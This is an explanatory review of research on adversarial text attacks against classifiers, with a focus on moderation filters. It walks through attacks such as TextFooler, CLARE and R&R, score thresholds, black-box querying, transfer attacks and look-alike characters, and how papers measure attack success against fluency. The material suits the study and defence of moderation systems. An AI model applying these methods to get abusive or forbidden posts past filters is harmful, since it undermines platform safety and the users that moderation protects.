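# The trade-off between attack success and fluency in adversarial text against content moderation

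## What is adversarial text, and what does it have to achieve?

Adversarial text is text that someone has altered to make an automated classifier mislabel it. A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that sorts inputs into categories such as spam and not spam, or favourable and unfavourable reviews. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give a typical example in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. A review told readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and a classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, correctly labelled it negative. When an attack program changed "film" to "films", the classifier labelled the review positive.

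A mislabelled film review does little harm, but some classifiers are moderation filters, which score posts for abuse, spam or misinformation. The same kind of edit can get a forbidden post past these filters and onto a platform. However, edits that reverse the classifier's answer often make the text ungrammatical or odd, or remove its meaning, and an author gains very little from an insult that nobody recognises as one. Researchers usually describe this conflict as a trade-off between attack success and fluency, although "fluency" here covers several different things.

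### How a moderation pipeline handles a post

A platform sends each new post to a moderation classifier, which returns one or more scores. OpenAI's free moderation service, for example, returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, plus a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. The platform chooses the threshold at which it acts on a score. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human review team.

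Human moderators enter the pipeline at different points. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, describes three arrangements: a moderator decides with the score as a guide, a moderator reads only the posts that score close to the threshold, or the threshold alone determines the outcome. Jigsaw, the Google company behind the widely used Perspective API, discourages full automation. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), its systems may remove a post automatically when they rate a violation as nearly certain, and otherwise queue it for human review. User reports can also bring a post to a reviewer, but Meta resolves some of them automatically.

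How far an attacker has to lower a post's score depends on whether borderline posts go to a human moderator. Suppose a forum deletes posts that score 0.9 or more and sends posts between 0.6 and 0.9 to a moderator. An edit that lowers a post's score from 0.95 to 0.7 avoids automatic deletion but puts the post in front of a person, who may find the strange wording more suspicious than the original. To avoid review as well, the edit has to bring the score below 0.6. If the forum had no human review, a score just below 0.9 would be enough. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) makes this point about the image rules of the social network Bluesky, which apply fixed cut-offs such as 0.96 for self-harm. A post just under the cut-off can pass unlabelled even if a human reviewer would plainly see the violation.

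People do a shrinking share of content moderation at the largest platforms. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, relayed an Axios report in June that AI already did half of Meta's content review. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people remain in charge of the most consequential decisions, such as final appeals over disabled accounts. With fewer moderators reading borderline posts, clumsy wording is less likely to stop a post before publication, but the post must still work on the readers its author wanted to reach.

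### Why text has no invisible change

The study of adversarial inputs first grew quickly with images, where an attack can succeed without visibly reducing the image's quality. Pixel values lie on a fine scale, so an attacker can change every pixel in a photograph by an amount too small to see. Thousands of these changes add up inside the classifier until it mislabels the picture.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) explains why the method used on images does not carry over to text. Text is made of separate symbols, so it cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Neural networks convert words into lists of numbers, and an attacker can adjust those numbers slightly, as if they were pixels, but the result usually corresponds to no word. The smallest possible edit is therefore a whole character or word, which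 a reader can notice and a spelling checker may correct. A small edit can also change the meaning of a text. Deleting "not" can reverse a sentence, whereas changing a single pixel does not turn a picture of a cat into a picture of another animal.

Morris and colleagues conclude that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. This holds for changes to wording, but not for every change to the underlying characters. Computer character sets include letters that look alike on screen and characters that display as nothing, so two strings can differ for a machine and look identical to a reader. A platform can convert such characters to a standard form before scoring the post. Since a reader will see any change to the wording, researchers who study adversarial text have to decide which changes are acceptable, a question that image researchers could mostly avoid.

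### The formal definition

Morris and colleagues answer with a definition in two parts. Let F be the classifier, x a text that F labels correctly, and x′ an altered version of x. The goal function G(F, x′) is true when the alteration has had the effect the attacker wanted on the classifier. The constraints C₁ to Cₙ are further yes-or-no tests, each of which compares the altered text with the original. Then x′ is a successful adversarial text if

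G(F, x′) is true, and Cᵢ(x, x′) is true for every i from 1 to n.

The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The two goals are the same for a filter that only separates "allowed" from "forbidden".

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) repeats an older formulation, in which the attacker looks for the x′ with the smallest distance ‖x′ − x‖ for which the classifier scores the target label at least as high as every other label. This suits images, where a small distance in pixel values means a small visible difference. No single distance works this way for text, so a list of separate tests describes the attack more accurately.

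Morris and colleagues sort the tests into four kinds and illustrate them with a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

A constraint on meaning rules out changing "summer's" to "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Such a constraint is usually meant to keep the correct label the same, and it usually does. But if the task is to tell Early Modern English from Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning and changes the correct label.

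A grammar constraint rules out ungrammatical text such as "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs this constraint, because the essay must still pass as competent prose.

Overlap constraints limit how far an adversarial text can differ from the original in its characters, often by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" fails because it has too many of these edits. Overlap is a poor guide to meaning, though, since four substitutions turn "summer" into "winter".

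Finally, a non-suspicion constraint requires the text to appear unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is grammatical and keeps the sense, but a reader who knows Shakespeare will suspect that someone has altered it. The constraint depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework may look strange in an academic paper. It can also be unnecessary. For example, people who download a pirated document know that somebody has altered it and do not mind as long as they can read it.

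Not every attack is meant to satisfy all four. Word-substitution attacks, which replace individual words until the label changes, are generally presented as doing so. Attacks that misspell words do not preserve grammar, and paraphrase attacks, which rewrite phrases or whole sentences, do not preserve overlap with the original text.

### Counting successes, and what the attacker knows

The attack success rate is the share of attempted texts for which an attack finds a version that satisfies the definition. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 film reviews correctly. The attack starts from those 900 and finds a successful alteration for 720 of them, so its success rate is 720/900, or 80%. Some papers instead report the classifier's accuracy after the attack, which here is 18%, because it still labels 180 of the 1,000 reviews correctly. Neither figure measures how many versions the attack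 tried, so a review that took two thousand tries counts the same as one that took a single try.

An attack's success rate means little without the constraints on how it may change the text. With no constraints, an attack could "succeed" on every negative review by replacing it with a positive one. Even moderate changes to the constraints can have a large effect. When Morris and colleagues tightened those of one well-known attack, its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

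The rate also leaves out every text that the classifier gets wrong before anyone alters it. Such texts need no attack to get past a moderation filter, and there can be many of them. In tests during 2024, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective API missed 75.4% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of hate speech that mostly avoids slurs.

How an attack proceeds depends on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals, including its parameters, and calculate how strongly each word pushes the score up or down. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts, called queries, and observe the responses. Commercial moderation services give outsiders black-box access. If the response includes a score, the attacker learns from every query whether an edit helped. An ordinary user of a platform learns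 only whether the post stayed up, so an edit that lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.91 looks the same as an edit that did nothing.

An attacker in that position can still develop attacks on a different model. Zhang and colleagues describe a method from image research that trains a substitute model on the target's outputs, then attacks the substitute with full knowledge of its internals. Testing one classifier with texts made to fool another is called a transfer attack.

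### Five properties that papers blur

The constraints cover what an attack program checks, but researchers use inconsistent terms for how the text reads to people. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues examined 165 papers in which people judged computer-generated text and found so many different quality criteria that results were hard to compare. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) collects published definitions, including one that defines fluency as correct grammar and easy understanding and another that defines readability in terms of error rates and fluency. Under the rating guide in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), English counts as natural as long as it is grammatical.

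At least five properties of adversarial text need separate names. The examples below alter a negative review, "The film was dull from start to finish." Each example fails on one property and does reasonably well on the other four.

| Property | Question | Version that fails on this property |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Does the text read smoothly? | "The film, which my brother, who likes such things, chose, was dull." |
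| Grammaticality | Does it follow the rules of grammar? | "Me and my brother found the film dull from start to finish." |
| Naturalness | Does it seem that a person wrote it? | "As a valued customer, I found the film dull from start to finish." |
| Validity | Do people still give it the original label? | "The film was gripping from start to finish." |
| Readability | Can a reader recover the intended message? | "What a letdown: it was the Harrogate business all over again." |

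Anyone would recognize the sentence in the last row as a complaint, so it keeps its label and is valid, but only a reader who remembers the Harrogate business learns from it that the film was dull. The reverse combination is common online. For example, "teh flim was dul form start to finsh" is neither fluent nor correct, yet most people can easily tell that the writer disliked the film.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) study whether human readers find adversarial text valid and natural. They measure naturalness by whether readers suspect that a computer has altered the text. They argue that a text lacking either property is no real threat. For example, hate speech fails if nobody perceives it as hateful, and readers can spot a phishing email by its awkward English. The misspelled review suggests one limit to that argument, because readers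 can suspect that a text has been altered and still understand its message.

The four constraints only partly match these five properties. Meaning constraints stand in for validity, grammar constraints for grammaticality, and non-suspicion constraints for naturalness. Overlap constraints match none of the properties, and no constraint covers readability or fluency. This is one reason why papers measure fluency with a metric from outside the scheme.

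### Perplexity and semantic similarity

That number is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text from left to right and assigns each word a probability, given the words before it. If a text has N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a model gives the three words of "The film dragged" the probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Their product is 0.001, and raising it to the power −1/3 gives a perplexity of 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words at each step. If "dawdled" replaces "dragged" and the model gives it a probability of 0.00005, the product falls to 0.000001 and the perplexity rises to 100.

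Because of the exponent, an improbable word raises perplexity less in a longer text. The swap made one word a thousand times less probable, which multiplied the perplexity of a three-word text by ten. In a thirty-word text, it would multiply the perplexity by only about 1.26 if the other probabilities stayed the same. The formula also contains no rules of grammar, although Zhang and colleagues list perplexity among the measures of grammar and syntax. "The film dawdled" is grammatically correct despite its higher perplexity.

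To check whether an altered sentence keeps the original's meaning, attack programs often use a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The program treats the lists for the original and altered sentences as vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle grows.

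Either number becomes a constraint when the attack's designer sets a cut-off for it, such as a maximum perplexity or a minimum cosine similarity. A lenient cut-off raises the success rate.

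## Why does fooling a classifier tend to spoil the text?

Attack programs mostly choose edits by how much they change the classifier's score. They usually check meaning and grammar only with pass-or-fail tests, which miss many problems. The program then picks the passing edit that changes the score most, even if it reads badly.

### A word-substitution attack, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a word-substitution attack that later researchers used as a standard comparison. One of its targets was a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes text word by word. The scores in the walk-through below are invented.

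TextFooler first measures each word's importance by deleting only that word, submitting the shortened review to the classifier and recording how far the score for "negative" falls. Suppose the full review scores 0.95. If it scores 0.70 without "contrived" and 0.94 without "characters", the importance of "contrived" is 0.25 and that of "characters" is 0.01. When a deletion changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance. It then sets aside function words such as "the" and "when", because swapping them would break the grammar, and sorts the rest by importance.

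For the top word, TextFooler finds up to 50 candidate replacements in a word embedding, a table that gives each word a list of numbers so that related words get similar lists. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech from the original. It puts each remaining candidate into the review, uses a sentence encoder to compare the sentence before and after the swap, and drops the candidate if the similarity is below a cut-off. It then tests the remaining candidates on the classifier.

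If any candidate replacement changes the label, TextFooler keeps the one that leaves the review closest in meaning to the original, and the attack ends. Otherwise it keeps the swap that most lowers the classifier's score for the original label and moves on to the next word in the ranking. Until the final swap, TextFooler uses similarity only to decide which candidates to consider, so it picks a clumsy replacement that lowers the score by 0.11 over a graceful one that lowers it by 0.10.

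At its best, TextFooler can fool a classifier with changes as small as those in this review. It replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and these three swaps were enough for the classifier to label the review positive. The results were worse when Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, ran it on "This film offers many delights and surprises", which became "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises."

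On film reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The attack works because it changes the few words that most influence the score. In a film review, those are often the words a human reader needs to understand what the critic thought.

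### Where the awkwardness comes in

The first reason is that close neighbours in an embedding are seldom synonyms. Jin and colleagues used an embedding designed to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart, but it still produces mostly unsuitable words. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took words that TextFooler had changed in news stories and looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of each in WordNet, a database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense. About one was a synonym in another sense, one or two were other forms of the same word, and the remaining 27 were none of these. WordNet is a strict test, since a word missing from its lists can still be a fair substitute, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the 27. Even so, a program that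 picks from such a list will usually pick a word that isn't a synonym.

Taking candidates from WordNet itself does not solve the problem, because most words have several senses. In the film review "I highly recommend it", the verb means "express a good opinion of", and WordNet offers "commend". It also lists "urge" and "advocate", which belong to a different sense of the verb and don't make sense in the review. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps by an attack that ignores word sense. About 75% used a synonym from the wrong sense and 20% used one from the right sense. Software assigned the senses, so the split is approximate. Jin and colleagues found the same fault in their own output, where "One man shows the ransom money" became "One man testify the ransom money".

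That sentence also has a verb in the wrong form, which is a common error. Different forms of one word lie even closer together in the embedding than true synonyms do, so a stricter similarity cut-off removes good synonyms and keeps swaps such as "recommends" for "recommend". Chiang and Lee found that LanguageTool, a popular grammar checker, misses most of these errors. They took 1,039 sentences in which it had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form, but it reported only 0.97 errors per sentence. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's cut-offs and added this checker, many of the remaining swaps were wrong verb forms.

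Each additional swap also makes an error more likely. If each swap has an 80% chance of being acceptable, a text with three swaps has a 51% chance of being acceptable throughout, and a text with nine has a 13% chance. TextFooler changed about nine words in a typical 39-word news story. In one such story, it changed "the chipmaker is building to deliver live television" to "the chipmaker is consolidation to doing viva television". Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) print this example beside the output of their own attack in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*.

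*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) estimates what share of successful attacks preserve the text's meaning. If a single word swap is acceptable with probability p, a text with i swaps is acceptable with probability pⁱ, and the paper averages this over the numbers of swaps that an attack makes. With p taken from human ratings of single swaps, the estimate for TextFooler was about 4%. The formula treats swaps as independent, but each one changes the context of the next. Hauser and colleagues argue that the true figure is probably lower, since readers forgive one odd word more easily than five.

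TextFooler's similarity check makes the accumulation of small changes worse because it compares each new version with the previous one, not with the original text. A series of permitted steps can therefore take the text far from the original. When Hauser and colleagues kept the same cut-off but compared every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on news stories fell from 85% to 25%.

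They also noticed that the attacks favour rare words. In the news data, the median word that TextFooler removed had appeared 736 times in the classifier's training set, and the median replacement had appeared 18 times. For restaurant and business reviews, the figures were 4,240 and 19. This preference for rare words is probably the most direct link between attack success and poor fluency. A classifier has had little chance to learn what a rare word implies, so its score is more likely to be wrong and the attack is more likely to succeed. A language model also gives rare words a low probability, so using them raises the text's perplexity.

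### The arithmetic of the search

A strict filter would remove many of these faults, but it would also leave the attack with far fewer texts to try. Suppose a program can change any of three words in a review and has 50 candidate replacements for each. Each position then has 51 options, counting the original word, so there are 51³ − 1 = 132,650 altered versions. If the filter leaves only 2 candidates per position, there are 3³ − 1 = 26.

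Suppose also that each version independently has a 1% chance of fooling the classifier. With M versions, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^M.

At least one version is nearly certain to fool the classifier if there are 132,650 to try, but the chance falls to about 23% if there are only 26. The classifier and each version's chance of fooling it are the same in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from having fewer versions to try.

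Real versions are not independent, because they share words. If replacing "dull" with "leaden" doesn't change the score, all 2,601 versions that contain "leaden" are less likely to succeed. If all the versions succeeded or failed together, the chance of success would be 1% whether there were 26 of them or 132,650. The filter also removes rare and wrong-sense words, which are often the effective ones, so the 26 surviving versions may well have less than a 1% chance each. No practical attack tries every combination. TextFooler settles one position before it starts on the next, so it would test at most 150 swaps here. It needed 166 queries on average for the film reviews, including those for ranking the words.

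Experiments show the same pattern as the invented numbers. Li, Zhang and colleagues added a language model to TextFooler to reject candidates that did not fit their context. On Yelp reviews, with a BERT classifier as the target, average perplexity fell from 163 to 90 and the attack's success rate fell from 77% to 34%. The number of added grammar errors barely changed, from 1.23 to 1.21 per text.

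Li and colleagues' attack, CLARE, takes its candidate words from a language model and keeps only those above a minimum probability. When they removed the minimum, CLARE's success rate on news stories rose from 79% to 96%, but perplexity nearly doubled, from 86 to 163, and grammar errors rose from 0.17 to 0.71 per text.

### Fluent words with the wrong meaning

CLARE uses a masked language model, which is trained to predict words hidden in ordinary text from the words on both sides. BERT was first trained this way, and researchers later adapted it to classification. Such a model seems well suited to suggesting replacement words for an attack, because it ranks them by how well they fit the whole sentence. A word embedding gives the same neighbours for "poor" in every sentence, so an attack that relies on one can change "The restaurant service was poor" to "The restaurant service was broke".

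But the gap-filling model has no information about the original word. In "The food was ___", both "good" and "bad" are likely guesses. Garg and Ramakrishnan give this example as a weakness of their own method. A high probability means only that a word is plausible in that position, and the opposite of the original word is often as plausible as a synonym. Among BERT's top 30 guesses for each hidden word in news stories, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.08 synonyms in the right sense and 0.06 antonyms.

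One remedy is to let the model see the original word. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma et al., 2020) points out that a model shown "I like the ___" could guess "dog" as easily as "cat", so it gives BERT the complete sentence and takes the most probable words for that position. In Chiang and Lee's count, this raised the number of synonyms with the right sense from 0.08 to 0.14 per 30 candidate words, and the number of antonyms from 0.06 to 0.09. For sentiment classification, BERT-Attack also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

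The other common remedy is a sentence-similarity check, but sentence encoders give similar results for two sentences that share most of their words, even when the changed word alters the meaning. In Chiang and Lee's tests, replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even after ten words were swapped for random common ones, the average score stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher, while many attacks set their cut-off at about 0.85 or below. So "the food was bad" can pass as a fluent and similar version of "the food was good". If the classifier then correctly labels it negative, the program still records a successful attack.

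*R&R* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2021) combines the two sources of candidates. Its attack multiplies the language model's probability for a word by a weight, taken from word embeddings, that is high when the word restores the meaning lost with the hidden words. A word is therefore unlikely to be proposed unless both values are reasonably high. In an invented example, "bad" might have a probability of 0.30 and a weight of 0.02, while "tasty" has 0.10 and 0.50. The products are 0.006 and 0.05, so the attack would propose "tasty" about eight times as often.

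### Writing fluency into the objective

A filter treats all the texts that pass it as equally good. An attack can instead include fluency in the quantity that it tries to improve, so that every bit of awkwardness has a price. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, do this in a white-box attack that minimises a weighted loss:

loss = fooling loss + λ_lm × NLL + λ_sim × (1 − similarity).

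The fooling loss falls as a wrong label's score rises relative to the right label's, and reaches zero when the wrong label leads by a set margin. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is the sum of −log p over the words of the text, so this term penalises surprising wording. Dividing NLL by the number of words and taking the exponential gives perplexity. The last term compares the altered text with the original, using lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. The weights λ_lm and λ_sim control how heavily poor fluency and lost similarity count.

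Text cannot change by small amounts, so Guo and colleagues adjust a table of probabilities that covers every possible word or word fragment at every position. They use the model's internals to work out which way to shift the probabilities, then draw texts from the finished table until one fools the classifier.

Researchers ran one attack on a news story about Turkey's talks on joining the European Union, with and without a term that rewards fluent text. Without the term, the attack produced fragments such as "accessrage negotiations" and "Thecom Commission". With it, the altered story said a "eurozone Union" was about to approve "accession talks with Barcelona". This version is much easier to read, and the classifier labelled it business instead of world news with full confidence. The fluency term removed the non-words but didn't stop the attack from replacing Turkey with Barcelona.

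Raising the similarity weight keeps the edited text closer to the original. Guo and colleagues tried weights of 10, 20 and 50 in transfer attacks on several classifiers. At higher weights, they had to submit more texts to reach the same success rate. An attacker with a limited number of queries is therefore less likely to succeed at a higher weight.

Xu and colleagues blame the usual habit of putting the score first for two kinds of damage: it leads attacks to change the words that matter most to the meaning, and to bring in rare ones. Their attack, R&R (for "rewrite and rollback"), instead rewrites randomly chosen spans of up to three or so words and judges each result by a combined "critique score":

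C = w_ppl × min(1 − ppl(u)/ppl(x), 0)
 + w_sim × min(sim(u, x) − 0.95, 0)
 + w_clf × min(log p_wrong − log p_right, 0).

Here x is the original text, u the altered one, ppl the perplexity and sim the cosine similarity from a sentence encoder. The last line uses the classifier's probabilities for the most probable wrong label and the right label. No term can exceed zero, so a text gets the best possible score, C = 0, if its perplexity is no higher than the original's, its similarity is at least 0.95 and the wrong label is at least as probable as the right one. R&R always accepts a rewrite that raises C, and accepts one that lowers C by d with probability e^(−d). Every ten steps, if the text is misclassified, R&R also undoes any edits that aren't needed to keep it misclassified.

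The published weights are 5 for perplexity, 20 for similarity and 2 for the classifier. In an invented example, the first edit doubles the perplexity, lowers the similarity to 0.90 and moves the classifier from 90% confidence in the right label to an even split between two labels. The table shows how doubling each weight changes the edit's chances.

| Weights | C before the edit | C after the edit | Chance that R&R accepts it |
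|---|---|---|---|
| As published | −4.4 | −6.0 | 20% |
| Perplexity weight doubled | −4.4 | −11.0 | 0.1% |
| Similarity weight doubled | −4.4 | −7.0 | 7% |
| Classifier weight doubled | −8.8 | −6.0 | 100% |

The weights determine how much awkwardness an attack accepts in exchange for success, and no setting is neutral. Still, a better search can improve both fluency and success. R&R can accept an edit that reads well and helps later, even if it has no immediate effect on the classifier. When Xu and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.95, R&R fooled a BERT classifier on 63% of film reviews, against 26% for TextFooler, and its texts had lower perplexity. In one review that began "don't be fooled by the impressive cast list", changing "the" to "this" was enough. Some of the damage that earlier attacks did to their texts came from poor searching and wasn't needed to fool the classifier.

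In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) first ran an ordinary attack, designed only to fool the classifier, on four film reviews. As the fooling score rose, the attack replaced more words and the text became less similar to the original. Their own program, HydraText, treats fooling the classifier, replacing few words and staying close to the original as three separate goals, with no fixed rate for trading one against another. It searches with an evolutionary algorithm, which varies a population of texts and keeps the better ones. Fluency is not one of the three goals, though Liu and colleagues suggest adding it.

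### What each kind of edit damages

All of these attacks work on whole words, though Guo's also works on fragments. Other kinds of edit tend to fail in other ways. The examples below alter the review "The film was dull from start to finish."

| Kind of edit | Example | What it tends to damage | What it tends to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character change | "The flim was dlul from start to finish." | Fluency, correct spelling | Validity, readability |
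| Word swap | "The film was blunt from start to finish." | Validity, naturalness and often grammar | Sentence structure, most of the wording |
| Word insertion | "The film was hardly dull from start to finish." | Validity | Every original word, often fluency |
| Paraphrase | "From its first scene to its last, the film took its time." | Validity, overlap with the original | Fluency, grammar |

Character changes look the worst but often harm the message least. However, a spelling checker can undo many of them, as Li, Zhang and colleagues note in the CLARE paper.

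Inserting words can change what a text means, even though automatic measures score insertions well because they remove nothing. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests, attacks that only inserted words scored higher on sentence similarity than attacks that replaced existing ones, but one insertion turned a film into a "lovely film platform". In a story about a failed spell, CLARE changed "nothing happened" to "nothing unexpected happened", which is fluent but implies that the spell may have worked.

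Unlike misspellings, which make the text look wrong but usually preserve its meaning, paraphrases can be smooth and grammatical while changing the original's claim, emphasis or tone. Large language models now write smoother paraphrases than the systems of 2018 or 2020 did, but their paraphrases can still change the meaning.

### When the word that raises the score is the offence

In moderation, changing the word that triggers the classifier can also remove the violation, a problem that rarely arises with news stories. Suppose a forum forbids insults and someone posts "The referee is a clown." An attack that deletes each word in turn will find that "clown" accounts for nearly the whole score. It will then search for similar words and may choose "entertainer". "The referee is an entertainer" is grammatical, fluent and close to the original in wording, and it gets a low score. The classifier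 is correct to allow the new post because it no longer insults anyone, but the program counts the attack as a success because it still uses the original label.

Topic classifiers are easier to fool without spoiling the text than moderation classifiers are. A topic classifier may rely heavily on a company's name to label a story as technology news, so an attack can change the name while the rest of the story still makes the topic plain. A short insult may have no other text to convey the offence. To lower the score and keep the offence, the attacker needs wording that readers recognise as offensive but the classifier scores as acceptable. If a classifier's labels matched readers' judgements on every post, any edit that brought the score below the threshold would also remove the violation. Evasion therefore depends on cases where the labels and judgements differ, and a better classifier leaves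 fewer of them.

Xu and colleagues provide some evidence on how often the violation disappears. They asked paid workers whether altered sentences still belonged to their original class, scoring yes as 1, unsure as 0.5 and no as 0. TextFooler's sentences averaged 0.88 or more on news stories, film reviews and questions, but only 0.46 on a hate-speech dataset. The damage depends on the attack, since CLARE averaged 0.81 and R&R 0.76 on the same dataset. CLARE scored slightly lower on film reviews, at 0.74, than on hate speech. With 100 sentences per attack and two workers for each, small differences mean little, but TextFooler's drop is too large to dismiss.

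Jin and colleagues attacked fake-news classifiers and found it easy to get a real article labelled fake, but much harder to get a fake one labelled real. Someone trying to evade moderation has the harder task of getting forbidden text labelled as allowed. A success rate that pools both directions can therefore make evasion look easier than it is.

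## How do attack papers measure and report the trade-off?

An attack that fools a classifier on 60% of texts but produces text that reads well and keeps its meaning may be better than one that succeeds on 80%. Researchers report success and text quality together in several ways, and the choice of format can decide which attack looks best.

### Success and quality in separate columns

The simplest format puts the success rate and each measure of quality in separate columns. Li and colleagues use it to compare their CLARE attack with rival attacks. The table shows their figures for attacks on a BERT classifier of news stories. The unaltered stories had an average perplexity of 63.

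| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors per text | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331 | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| TextFooler with a language-model filter | 23.1% | 21.9% | 145 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 91 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

CLARE has the best figure in every column, so a reader doesn't have to weigh one column against another. The two versions of TextFooler are harder to compare because the filter lowers both the perplexity and the success rate, as it does on Yelp reviews. The table doesn't show whether the lower perplexity is worth the lower success rate.

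The columns also cover different sets of texts. Li and colleagues calculate the success rate over all attempts but average the quality measures over successful attacks only, so an attack can score well on quality by failing on the difficult texts. Suppose attack A fools a classifier on 10 easy reviews out of 100, with an average similarity of 0.90. Attack B fools it on the same 10 with an average similarity of 0.95, and on 40 harder reviews with an average of 0.75. B's overall average is 0.79, so A looks more faithful to the originals, even though B averaged higher on the 10 reviews where both succeeded.

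### Success above a quality threshold

Other papers set a minimum quality and count only the attacks that meet it. Liu and colleagues, for example, treat an attack as a failure if it changes more than 25% of the words. This gives a single number that is easy to compare, but a successful attack that changes 24% of the words counts the same as one that changes 2%, while one that changes 26% counts as a failure.

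Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, object that there is no easy way to choose a threshold that guarantees a text's correct label stays the same after the text is changed. They ask how many words a program could replace in a real news story before the story stopped being credible. The answer probably depends on the task.

The reported success rate also depends on when the researchers apply the threshold. If the attack program checks it at every step, the program can drop a swap that fails and look for another. If the researchers apply it only to the finished texts, a text below the threshold counts as a failure even if other swaps would have passed. Say an attack fools a classifier on 80 of 100 reviews, but 50 of those 80 are below the threshold. Researchers who check only the finished texts would report a success rate of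 30%. With the threshold built into the search, the same attack might find acceptable versions of 20 of the 50 and reach 50%.

### Curves and matched success rates

Researchers can run an attack at many thresholds and plot the results instead of settling on one threshold. Li and colleagues varied the thresholds that decide which replacement words an attack may consider, then plotted success rate against similarity to the original text on one graph and against perplexity on another. Their attack, CLARE, kept more similarity than its rivals as its success rate rose.

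Curves can show that one attack is better at every setting, or that the ranking changes partway along. Li and colleagues treat a larger area under the curve as a better trade-off. However, the area gives equal weight to every part of the curve, including settings where the text is nearly unreadable or the attack hardly ever works. If two curves cross, the attack with the larger area may be worse in the range that matters to a particular platform. Each point is still an average over only the texts that the attack successfully altered at that setting.

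A related method holds the success rate roughly constant and compares quality. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) tuned four attacks to bring a classifier's accuracy on short Yelp reviews into each of three bands. The classifier, an LSTM, labelled 96.8% of the unaltered reviews correctly. The attacks included HotFlip, which is a white-box attack, and the researchers' own text generator, which learns from the classifier in advance and needs no queries afterwards. The table gives similarity to the original out of 100, then a fluency score from a language model, where closer to zero is better.

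| Attack | Accuracy 80–90% | Accuracy 70–80% | Accuracy 60–70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 88.7, −1.8 | 84.1, −2.9 | 82.6, −3.7 |
| Xu and colleagues' generator | 83.5, −3.8 | 74.6, −5.6 | 67.0, −7.3 |
| HotFlip | 47.9, −7.0 | 38.1, −7.8 | 36.3, −9.9 |

The fourth attack produced mostly gibberish. All of the attacks produced worse text as they fooled the classifier more often, but the table shows that some lost more quality than others. From the mildest band to the harshest, the generator lost 16.5 points of similarity and TextFooler lost 6.1.

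The matching is loose because the bands are ten points wide. In the mildest band, HotFlip had cut accuracy to 80.3% and the generator only to 87.7%, so any loss of fluency in HotFlip's text came with more attack success. Some attacks can't reach the harsher bands. TextFooler, for example, never got a second classifier's accuracy below 80%. Xu and colleagues deliberately kept success rates low so that human raters could make sense of the texts. Even in the harshest band, the attacks fooled the classifier on only about a third of the reviews it had labelled correctly, so the comparison can't show how the texts would read at a success rate of 80% or 90%.

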